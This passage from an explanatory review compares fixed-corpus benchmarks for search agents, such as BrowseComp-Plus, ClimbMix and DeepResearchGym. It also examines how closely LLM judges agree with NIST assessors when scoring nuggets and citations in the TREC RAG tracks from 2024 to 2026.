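| Correct answers (%) | No retriever | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
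| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The dense retriever added 14 points to GPT-5's score, 21 to GPT-4.1's and 10 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the benefit of a better retriever depends on the model. It also cut GPT-5's average number of searches per question from 23.2 to 21.7, and the cost of the whole test from $400 to $361. This comparison can't be made with live search, because nobody can swap Google's retriever for another and keep the documents the same.

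Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, so it did not have to search, and its score rose to 93.5 percent. Annotators reviewed the 54 questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents answered them. GPT-4.1 therefore had more difficulty finding the evidence than understanding it.

The contrast is even greater for Qwen3-32B, a small open model, which scored 10.4 percent when it had to search and 83.3 percent when it received the evidence. It averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool. Its low score was therefore mostly due to bad searching. On the live web, the same score could also have been due to a bad search engine or bad reading.

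However, answering from supplied evidence is easier than searching for it, even with an excellent search engine. The input contains no distracting pages, and the model does not have to choose when to stop searching. The 93.5 percent is best read as a check on the corpus and a rough upper limit for GPT-4.1, not as the score it would get with a better retriever.

The labels also let researchers test retrievers without an agent. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2 percent of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5 percent for the dense retriever. But GPT-5 found 61.7 percent of the evidence documents across its searches with BM25, because it wrote its own queries and could use what it learned from earlier results. A retriever's score on the original question can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is to an agent.

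The scores without a retriever are a reason for caution, because Chen and colleagues suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have seen BrowseComp during training, which a fixed corpus cannot prevent.

Smaller design choices also affected scores when the corpus, model and first-stage retriever stayed the same. GPT-4.1's score with the dense retriever rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent when it could open full documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. In a separate test, its score rose from 35.4 to 47.1 percent when another model reordered the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them.

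### Scores on the leaderboard and since

Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* publishes the benchmark's results. At first, GPT-4.1 judged whether answers were correct. The organisers now prefer Qwen3-32B for new entries, because anyone can keep a copy of an open model, whereas OpenAI may withdraw GPT-4.1. The change had little effect on existing scores. For example, GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B went from 70.1 to 71.7 percent for the same answers.

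Other changes had much larger effects. Tevatron lists two results for gpt-oss-120B with BM25, both from the benchmark's own team. The model scored 29.2 percent in August 2025 with an average of 19 searches, and 43.6 percent in December with an average of 47. The results file has a column for the scaffold, the program that runs the agent, but that column is empty for both entries. A second team could use the same documents, model, retriever and judge and still get a score 14 points away from the published one.

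The highest score on the leaderboard is 80.0 percent, for a system based on GPT-5-mini. But the leaderboard's newest entry is from February 2026, and other researchers have since reported much higher scores. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three agent programs that used the same index of passages and the same judge. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7 percent with Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.5 percent with OpenResearcher and 94.9 percent with their own program, CORE.

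CORE is designed to give the agent less irrelevant text. It retrieves passages of up to about 1,000 tokens, reranks them and returns only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can then request surrounding text, and CORE leaves out snippets the agent has already seen. Vuong and colleagues added these features in stages for a smaller model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B. It scored 4.6 percent without tools, 62.6 percent with basic retrieval, 70.8 percent with reranking and snippets, and 80.1 percent with the complete program. On live search, changes in the results could have affected any of these scores.

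BrowseComp-Plus can still distinguish between systems like these. The gap between OpenResearcher and CORE with GPT-5.4 is 29 questions out of 830, and the margin of error on each score is at most about two points. But CORE got only 42 questions wrong, and GPT-5.4 is already several versions old. The benchmark therefore has little room left to rank the strongest models, although it remains useful for comparing retrievers, agent programs and smaller models.

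Some developers already use it this way. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores only for models with up to 36 billion parameters. For larger models it uses the original BrowseComp on live search and notes that those scores are not strictly comparable because the agent programs differ. Top scores on the original are also close to the maximum. Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, lists a high of 92.2 percent, which OpenAI reported in July 2026 for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs four agents in parallel.

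### Adding more documents

A corpus of 100,000 pages, nearly all collected for these questions, could make searching unrealistically easy. To test this, Chen and colleagues added educational web pages from the public FineWeb-Edu collection, bringing the total to 9,771,311. In the first version of the paper, they called this roughly ten times the original size, but it is almost 98 times. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 gives the same counts without that comparison.

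| Correct answers (%) | Original corpus | With FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, BM25 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1, dense retriever | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, dense retriever | 10.4 | 7.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the original corpus is large enough because the larger one does not change the ranking of retrievers and agents. The dense retriever still leads for both models, but its lead for Qwen3-32B shrinks from 57 questions to 14, which would be a considerable change for anyone deciding whether that retriever is worth its cost. The test also covers only two weak agents, which make fewer than two searches per question, so it provides little evidence about models such as GPT-5 that search more than 20 times.

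Retrieval scores also changed, with the share of evidence documents in the top 100 results falling from 47.7 to 37.6 percent for the dense retriever and rising from 4.7 to 8.0 percent for BM25. To see how the dense retriever's score could fall, suppose a question has six evidence documents and the retriever puts three of them in its top five, at ranks 1, 4 and 5. Recall in the top five is 3/6. If two new pages enter at ranks 2 and 3, the documents at ranks 4 and 5 move down to 6 and 7, and recall falls to 1/6.

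Adding pages to the corpus can lower a dense retriever's measured recall even if the new pages contain the same facts as the old ones, because the scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, as in TREC. The retriever scores each document separately, so new documents can push the old ones down the ranking but cannot reorder them. Measured recall can therefore only stay the same or fall.

BM25 can improve when the corpus grows because it weights each word by how rare it is in the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues think the larger corpus gives better estimates of that rarity. This seems plausible, since they collected the original pages by searching for the questions' topics, and the words in the questions are probably unusually common in those pages.

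A lower retrieval score therefore doesn't prove that the evidence got worse. The evidence probably did get worse in this case, because the dense retriever also led to fewer correct answers, and answer accuracy doesn't depend on the document labels.

Other search methods seem much more sensitive to corpus size. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents search the files directly with command-line tools such as grep, which finds lines that contain a given piece of text. On the original corpus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0 percent with these tools, compared with 69.0 percent with the dense retriever, and the test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440.

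In a test of 100 questions with GPT-5.4 nano, agents using command-line tools answered 73 correctly and agents using the dense retriever answered 45, although the command-line agents found 28 percent of the gold documents and the dense-retriever agents found 57 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the command-line agents' higher accuracy to precise searching within a document once the agent has found a useful one.

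They then added FineWeb pages and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. Doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the average number of tool calls from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 percent and 20 of the agents reached the limit on tool calls. Since 37.5 percent of 100 questions is not a whole number, the figure probably excludes those 20, and counting them as failures would lower accuracy to 30 percent. A team that tested this method only on the original corpus could easily conclude that retrievers are unnecessary, which would be wrong for a corpus four times as large.

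### The same questions on 553 million documents

Adding pages to BrowseComp-Plus makes the evidence harder to find but leaves it in place. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test by looking for the evidence in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. ClimbMix is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, and nobody chose its documents with these questions in mind.

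AI agents split each question into reasoning steps and looked for documents that supported every step. Other agents searched for alternative answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the findings. Only 80 of the 830 questions made it into the new benchmark, 37 of them unchanged. The researchers reworded or narrowed most of the other 43, and in some cases removed a clue.

A huge corpus can therefore lack the evidence for most of a set of obscure questions. The true share of answerable questions may be higher than one in ten, because the agents searched only with BM25 and needed support for every clue, including clues not needed to identify the answer. Relying on BM25 may also have selected questions that are relatively easy to answer with it.

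For the questions that did survive, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues list about 143 relevant documents per question in ClimbMix, many of them copies or near-copies, compared with 6.1 in the smaller BrowseComp-Plus corpus. Roughly one ClimbMix document in 3.9 million is relevant to a given question, compared with one in 16,000 in BrowseComp-Plus. Relevant documents are therefore about 235 times rarer in ClimbMix, a much smaller gap than the difference in corpus size suggests.

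With so many relevant documents, unjudged ones are a serious problem. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled candidates for judging, as TREC does, and included documents that the three tested agents had found. Language models made most of the judgments. An agent that searches differently might still find relevant documents that are not in the pool.

An agent can also answer correctly with low recall here, because it needs only one copy of each fact. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0 percent of the 80 questions correctly but found only 12.1 percent of the relevant documents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also measured the share of reasoning steps supported by the documents an agent found, which was 75.5 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

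The model answered 52.5 percent of the questions correctly without searching. Enlarging the corpus doesn't change what a model already knows, so fewer than half of these questions test its ability to search. The two open models in the test did much worse even with search. Gemma 4 31B answered 27.5 percent correctly and Qwen 3.5 9B answered 16.3 percent.

Vuong and colleagues used an earlier release with 57 questions to test their three agent programs on ClimbMix.

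| Correct answers (%) | GPT-5.4, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5.4, ClimbMix | Qwen3.8-27B, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.8-27B, ClimbMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7 | 50.9 | 77.7 | 33.3 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5 | 56.1 | 80.7 | 22.8 |
| CORE | 94.9 | 68.4 | 87.1 | 35.1 |

The benchmark is clearly harder on ClimbMix, and the programs' scores are further apart with GPT-5.4. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenResearcher beats Tongyi DeepResearch on the small corpus and loses to it on the large one. This is weak evidence that corpus size affects rankings, because the gap on the large corpus is only six questions. The questions also differ between the two corpora. Running the same 57 questions on both would show how much of the drop in scores is due to size.

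### A free search service for the research community

BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS start from questions and check that the corpus can answer them. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearchGym*, started from the search engine. They offer researchers a free search service over two large collections of English web pages, as a replacement for commercial APIs:

- ClueWeb22-B dates from 2022 and has about 87 million pages in English. It covers the most visited parts of the web, such as Wikipedia and major news sites, and a commercial search engine's estimates of each page's importance guided the selection.
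- The FineWeb collection is a crawl from December 2024 with over 180 million documents. It is more recent but contains more low-quality text.

The service uses an openly available dense retriever. Comparing a query with every page would be slow, so it uses an approximate method that follows links between similar documents. In tests on ClueWeb22-B, this method found between 90 and 95 percent of the ten documents that an exact search would return, depending on how thorough the search was. The more thorough setting raised the share of user-clicked pages that appeared in the top 100 results only from 78.1 to 78.4 percent.

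A separate function returns the saved text of any page in the collection. Anyone who later checks a citation can therefore read the same text the agent read, which is not possible when rechecking the audit by Liu and colleagues.

Ning and colleagues take their questions from Researchy Questions, a set of about 96,000 complex queries from Bing's logs. They chose the 1,000 test queries for which users had clicked on the most documents, and they score each report by how many key points from the clicked pages it covers. These pages are in ClueWeb22, so the corpus should contain much of what a good report needs. A fixed corpus may lack the evidence needed for other questions, as the search for BrowseComp evidence in ClimbMix showed. Ning and colleagues also warn that fixed collections cover new or time-sensitive subjects poorly.

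The service could close, as the Bing API did, but this would do less harm because Ning and colleagues have published the code. Researchers can also obtain both collections and run the search engine on their own computers.

### Size, age, access and cost

| Corpus | Documents | Date | Access | Evidence for the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 2025 | Free download | Checked for all 830 |
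| English Wikipedia (BrowseComp-Wikipedia) | 6.1 million | November 2023 | Free download | Checked for 232 |
| ClueWeb22-B, English part | About 87 million | 2022 | Research licence | Includes pages that users clicked on |
| FineWeb crawl | Over 180 million | December 2024 | Free download | Not checked |
| ClimbMix | 553 million | Published in 2025 | Free download | Checked for 423, including 80 from BrowseComp-Plus |

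Wikipedia is a compromise between a small collection built for a benchmark and a crawl of the web. It has millions of articles, a clear snapshot date and few duplicates. BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a separate set of questions that Vuong and colleagues also used, is much harder than BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 51.3 percent on it. DRBench Pro takes its scoring criteria from Wikipedia, so the corpus is certain to contain the material that a perfect report needs. But agents that work well on Wikipedia may struggle with web pages that are badly written, contradictory or promotional.

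The licences differ more than the table shows. Researchers must sign an agreement to use ClueWeb22 only for research. Chen and colleagues collected their pages from the open web and judge the legal risks minimal, although the pages still belong to other people. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues release only questions, answers and document numbers, so users must download ClimbMix separately.

Storage costs little for the small corpus but is a significant expense for the large ones. DeepResearchGym's retriever represents each document as 1,024 numbers, which take up about 4 kilobytes at standard precision. Excluding the text, these numbers would take up 0.4 gigabytes for a corpus the size of BrowseComp-Plus, about 360 for ClueWeb22-B and about 740 for FineWeb. The BM25 index for ClimbMix takes up 559 gigabytes, which Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues consider practical for academic research.

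For many teams, however, the language model costs more than the search. Chen and colleagues paid $1,842 to run Claude Opus 4 through BrowseComp-Plus once with the dense retriever, even though the searches were free. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) expands the corpus to a million documents but tests only 100 questions, because running and judging the agents is slow and expensive. With so few questions, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. A fixed corpus lets another team repeat such a test under the same conditions, but small differences between agents may still be due to chance.

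## Automatic scores set beside trained human assessors

BrowseComp-Plus asks for short answers, which a judge can compare with the correct one. Answers of several paragraphs are harder to score automatically, and Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's automatic scores with human scores for only three systems. The TREC RAG tracks of 2024 and 2025 allow a much larger comparison. Dozens of systems used the same fixed corpus to answer questions, and both NIST's assessors and language models judged the answers. The assessors and models ranked the systems similarly but often disagreed about individual answers.

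### The corpus, the tasks and the assessors

Both tracks used MS MARCO V2.1, a collection of about 11 million web documents. According to Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the organisers removed near-duplicates and cut the documents into 113.5 million passages of ten sentences. Neighbouring passages overlap by five sentences.

Teams could enter three tasks in both years:

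- Retrieval: return a ranked list of passages for each question.
- Augmented generation: write an answer from passages that the organisers have already retrieved. Every team has the same evidence, so the task compares only the writing.
- Retrieval-augmented generation: find the passages and write the answer.

Answers could be up to 400 words long, and teams had to list the passages cited for each sentence. In a fourth task, new in 2025, teams graded the relevance of passages as an assessor would.

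The 2024 questions came from recent Bing logs and needed long answers, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". In 2025 the organisers switched to "narratives" of two or three sentences, such as one describing an interest in the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and new equipment. A program generated the narratives from clusters of related queries because writing them by hand was too laborious (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). They are closer in length to the requests people make of deep research agents, but nobody typed them into a search engine.

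NIST's assessors could judge only part of the material.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 301 | 105 |
| Runs with written answers | 146 | 76 |
| Questions with human nugget judgments | 56 | 22 |
| Runs with human nugget judgments | 45 | 20 |
| Questions with human citation judgments | 36 | 17 |
| Runs with human citation judgments | 45 | 55 |

The assessors picked the 22 narratives from 2025 by preference, so the sample is not random. If they preferred clear or familiar subjects, people and models may agree less on the other 83.

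### From passages to a nugget score

The tracks score the content of an answer by its nuggets, using a method that TREC introduced in 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses language models to automate it. The 2024 version worked as follows:

1. A language model grades the retrieved passages for relevance and keeps those that are at least related to the question.
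2. GPT-4o reads these passages in batches and builds a list of at most 30 nuggets, each up to 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o marks each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o compares each answer with the list and decides whether the answer gives full, partial or no support for each nugget.
5. The program calculates the score.

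The main score is strict vital recall. If an answer fully supports *s* of the *v* vital nuggets, it scores *s*/*v*, with no credit for partial support. A run's score is the average of its answers' scores across all questions. Here are five of the automatic nuggets for the question about African rulers, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
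| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Full |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | None |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Full |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partial |

On these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 2/4, or 0.5. The track also reports a strict score over all nuggets, which here is 2/5, or 0.4.

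Assessors can take over any of the steps. For 36 of the 2024 questions, they judged the relevance of the passages and then edited a draft list of nuggets, which took about an hour per question. For another 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours each. At that rate, writing nuggets for all 301 questions would take about 750 hours, not counting the time to label answers. The assessor who prepared each list then labelled the answers without seeing any model's labels.

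A nugget score measures only which nuggets an answer includes, so adding a false statement does not lower the score. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) leaves fabricated content to the separate evaluation of citations.

### Weighted precision and recall

For citations, the judge reads a sentence and the passage it cites, then scores the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

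The track's example is an answer with three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing. The total credit is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

The half credit avoids one problem with ALCE, that a partly supporting source can count as irrelevant. But to save money, the track judges only the first citation of each sentence. For the earlier sentence about the declaration of independence in 1776 and the peace treaty in 1783, with one source for each event, ALCE would assess both sources together and give full marks, while the TREC method would assess only the first and give 0.5. Judging one citation per sentence also makes precision and recall identical for any run that cites something in every sentence, as many runs did.

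### Automatic and manual nuggets in 2024

Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic scores of 45 runs with the assessors' scores. For the 36 questions with edited nuggets, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of runs by strict vital recall was 0.887. Ignoring ties, the order differed for about 6 percent of pairs of runs.

Agreement was much lower for single questions. Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each question, and the taus averaged 0.490. On a typical question, the automatic scores and the assessors' scores therefore ordered about a quarter of the pairs of runs differently.

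For the 20 questions with nuggets written from scratch, the tau between the average scores was only 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains some of this, since 20 of the questions with edited nuggets gave 0.826. The remaining difference may be due to anchoring, where assessors who start from a model's draft tend to keep much of it. If so, the higher figure partly reflects the model's agreement with itself. The same caution applies to all the manual nugget scores from 2025, which use edited drafts.

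Agreement was higher when only the last step, judging whether an answer contains a nugget, was automated. With the edited nuggets held constant, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in this step. It labeled 27.2 percent of cases as full support, compared with their 35.6 percent, and used "partial support" nearly three times as often.

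Only one assessor labelled each answer, and Pradeep and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much two assessors would have differed. A tau of 0.662 could therefore be close to the agreement between two human assessors or well below it.

### Human and GPT-4o judgments of citations

For citations, there is some evidence about whether the assessors' or the model's labels were correct when they disagreed. Thakur and colleagues collected 10,907 human judgments and had GPT-4o judge the same sentences and passages. On 22 questions, the assessors labeled without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two matched 56 percent of the time.

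| Share of labels (%) | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41 | 46 |
| Partial support | 25 | 36 |
| No support | 35 | 18 |

Raters who used the three labels at these rates would agree 34 percent of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o also scored citations higher than the assessors did, with an average of 0.64 points compared with 0.53. Even so, the two sets of judgments ranked the runs similarly, with a tau above 0.79.

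On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Anchoring could explain this increase too, although the questions also differed.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements. On those from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the NIST assessor 31 percent of the time. Some of the assessors' errors were oversights. For example, an assessor chose "no support" for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes accepted a claim that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o typically erred by giving partial credit to a passage on the same theme or by missing information at the end of a sentence.

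Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task. The re-judging shows that the assessors' labels contain errors, so GPT-4o was right more often than the 56 percent match suggests. But one extra person re-judged only the disputed cases, and agreed with GPT-4o in only about half of them. The study did not measure how often the assessor and GPT-4o made the same mistake.

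A second language model would not have resolved the disagreement between GPT-4o and the human assessors. On the disputed cases from the first 22 questions, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) far more than with the assessors (−0.20). Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the 537 cases, so their agreement may reflect a shared tendency to choose that label rather than accurate judgment. This possibility matters whenever one model is used to check another's work.

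### Automating one stage at a time in 2025

In 2025, several language models drafted the nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and labelled the answers. Upadhyay and colleagues scored the runs in four ways, from mostly manual to fully automatic. The table below lists the five runs with the highest manual scores for strict vital recall. Assessors had edited the nuggets used in both columns, so the columns differ only in who decided whether an answer contained them.

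| Run | Assessors | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| auto_selected | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Five runs make ten pairs. Eight pairs are in the same order in both columns. The top two runs swap places, which makes one reversed pair, and the last two runs tie in GPT-4.1's scores. Tau is therefore (8 − 1) / 10, or 0.7. (This version of the measure, tau-a, counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement.)

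Every score rose by between 0.09 and 0.13, which tau does not measure. Across all 20 runs with manual scores, the average rose from 0.25 with human assessors to 0.34 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was therefore more lenient than the assessors in 2025, whereas GPT-4o had been stricter in 2024. No fixed correction would turn an automatic score into a human one, and a rise in automatic scores from one year to the next could come entirely from a change of judge.

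The same calculation for the other scoring methods gives an idea of which stage reduces agreement the most. These values come from the published scores, which have only two decimal places.

| Automated stages | Reversed pairs out of 190 | Tau, all 20 runs | Tau, top five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers to nuggets | 14 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Nuggets and matching | 19 | 0.76 | −0.1 |
| Relevance, nuggets and matching | 15 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

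Across all 20 runs, most of the loss comes from automating the matching, which reverses 14 pairs by itself. Automating the nuggets as well raises the total only to 19. Among the top five runs, however, the automatic nuggets reduce agreement more, lowering tau from 0.7 to −0.1. One likely reason is that a matching mistake affects one answer, whereas an unsuitable nugget affects every run's score on that question by favouring the runs that mention it, whether or not a reader would care about it.

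Automating the relevance judgments as well seems to help slightly, but the difference is only four pairs, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the scores of individual answers and found the most scatter when everything was automatic, less when assessors had judged the relevance of the passages, and least when they had also edited the nuggets. If people can do only part of the work, preparing the nuggets is probably the better use of their time, because each question needs only one set, while every new answer has to be matched against it.

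The rankings are also much less reliable at the top. Full automation gives a tau of 0.80 for all 20 runs, but 0.62 for the best ten and 0.2 for the best five. Manual scores for the 20 runs range from 0.06 to 0.39, so almost any sensible method can distinguish the best runs from the worst. The top five scores span only 0.08, so small errors can reorder them.

Automatic retrieval and citation scores ranked runs much as the human assessors did. For the main retrieval score, rankings based on automatic relevance judgments agreed with the assessors' rankings of 46 runs with a tau of about 0.92. For weighted recall, the open model GPT-OSS 120B reached a tau of about 0.84 on 55 runs, although it scored every run higher than the assessors did.

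A run can rank high on one measure and low on another. The run no-llm-refined had the highest weighted recall by the assessors' judgments (0.84) but the lowest strict vital recall of the 20 runs with manual scores (0.06). According to an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), the run's method was to string together source material, which a refiner then revised. As with the copying tricks on ALCE, such text is easy to support with a citation but may leave out most of what the reader wanted to know.

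### Why average rankings can agree when single scores do not

The 2025 relevance task shows the most striking contrast between grading individual passages and ranking retrieval runs. The best entry matched the assessor's exact grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, for only 34 percent of passages (kappa 0.21), and the organisers' ensemble of models matched it for 27 percent. Yet automatic grades ranked the retrieval runs with a tau of 0.92.

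Averaging explains most of this. Suppose the automatic score of an answer is

*h* + *b* + *e*,

where *h* is the assessor's score, *b* is a bias that is the same for every answer, and *e* is a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias raises or lowers all the runs equally, so it has no effect on their order. The random errors partly cancel out over many questions.

Suppose the human scores of two runs differ by 0.10 on every question. Each automatic score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28. On a single question, the automatic scores will put the two runs in the wrong order 36 percent of the time. When the scores are averaged over 22 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.28 / √22, or 0.06, and the runs will be in the wrong order only 5 percent of the time.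 For many pairs like this one, tau would be about 0.28 on single questions and 0.90 on the averages, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

If the two runs differ by only 0.02, as the top two did in 2025, the averages over 22 questions will be in the wrong order 37 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would take about 540 questions. This assumes an error of 0.2, but it suggests why automatic scoring is useful even when it is noisy, because a model can score all 105 narratives, or all 301 questions from 2024, for every run.

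Adding questions reduces only the errors that are unrelated to the system being scored. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, or to answers in its own style, a system that writes them gains on every question, and the advantage does not average out.

A user of these scores can therefore reasonably conclude that one system covers more of the expected facts than another if the gap is large, the average includes many questions and the same judge scored both. A developer can also use them to decide whether a change to a system helps on average. But the scores do not establish which of two systems with similar scores is better, and a score of 0.5 does not show that a system covers half of what people need. The scores are also not reliable enough to diagnose why a system failed on a particular question. Pradeep and colleagues call their method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

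### New nuggets and human preferences in 2026

The 2026 track moved to ClimbMix, the very large collection that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched for BrowseComp evidence. The track had 119 narratives and allowed answers of up to 1,024 words. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers dropped the augmented generation task, so every system had to find its own evidence. This is more realistic, but it makes differences in writing harder to separate from differences in searching.

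NIST assessed two batches of narratives. For the 17 in the first batch, people wrote lists of nuggets, the points a good answer should contain. For the 25 in the second, people wrote one set of nuggets and AutoNuggetizer generated another. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the answers to the nuggets in every case. Any difference between the two columns for the second batch therefore comes from the nuggets alone.

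| Strict vital recall | First batch, human list | Second batch, human nuggets | Second batch, automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the track | 0.892 | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| sol-research-first | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| Median of the track | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |

With automatic nuggets, the median score fell by about two thirds, but the drop varied widely between runs. The run sol-research-first lost only 0.035, while DMLabRAGMerge lost five sixths of its score. The order changed much less. Among the eight runs in the two papers, 24 of the 28 pairs are in the same order with both sets of nuggets, three are reversed and one is tied on the human nuggets. Despite this agreement on order, the two sets give very different impressions of how good a typical system is.

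Zendel and colleagues suspect that automatic nuggets favour long answers. For a given narrative, longer answers tended to score higher, and length correlated more strongly with scores from the automatic nuggets (0.72) than with scores from the human lists in the first batch (0.42). Length alone did not ensure a high score, however, since DMLabRAGMerge's answers averaged 996 words, more than any of the seven RMIT runs, and scored lower than all of them on the automatic nuggets.

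Close scores were again hard to interpret. Zendel and colleagues found no significant differences among their four leading runs on any of the track's coverage scores.

Assessors also compared answers side by side, and in the first batch the nugget scores did not predict which answers they preferred. The run owa-glm5, which uses an open model, covered fewer of the listed items than sol-research-first, but the assessors preferred it on 13 of the 17 narratives. On a narrative about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a quarter of the vital items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first covered three quarters and won six, with two ties.

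One possible reason is readability. Sentences in owa-glm5's answers averaged 22 words, compared with 35 in sol-research-first's. But the preference was no stronger on the narratives where the readability gap was larger, so Zendel and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

In the second batch, the preference was reversed, although the difference was not statistically significant. The assessors had to write nuggets from the documents before comparing the answers. This may have drawn their attention to the facts and away from the writing, in which case the procedure helped make their preference agree with the nugget scores. The results can't establish this because the narratives also differed between the batches. To test it, both groups of assessors would need to compare the same answers.

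### Reusing the nuggets

Soboroff and Awad objected to evaluations of generated text because someone has to judge every new answer. Published nuggets reduce the problem, because a new team can have a language model match its answers to nuggets that people have already edited. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) provides the questions, relevance judgments and nuggets for this purpose. Of the three automated methods in 2025, nugget matching also came closest to the assessors' ranking.

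The nugget list can miss important facts because it comes from passages that somebody judged relevant. A new system gets no credit for a fact that appears only in passages outside that set. Unjudged documents in older TREC collections present the same problem, which will matter more as systems get better at searching.

A new team also needs the same judge to compare its scores with published ones. If that judge is no longer available, the safest approach is to rescore the old runs with the new judge. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the difference between the systems with the difference between the judges, which did not have the same sign in 2024 and 2025.

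Researchers testing an automatic judge also need to know which human labels are independent of a model. For relevance judgments, the data from NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page record whether the assessor worked without help or knew the model's grade. TREC Auto-Judge (2025), the pilot for the AutoJudge track, compares automatic judges mainly by their Kendall's tau with the official system rankings. A judge could score well on that measure and still be wrong about many individual answers.

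## Tests of the automatic judges themselves

An LLM judge may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next, even though automatic scoring is supposed to be easier to repeat than human rating. Researchers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero. In tests published in 2026, verdicts still varied, and switching to a different judge generally changed the scores more than rerunning the same one.

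### The same judge, run again

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four LLM judges grade the same stored answers ten times, with the judges' versions fixed and their temperature set to zero. The answers came from ten language models on three general chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from an older model and picks the better one. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. These benchmarks don't involve search or citations, so the exact figures may not carry over to RAG.

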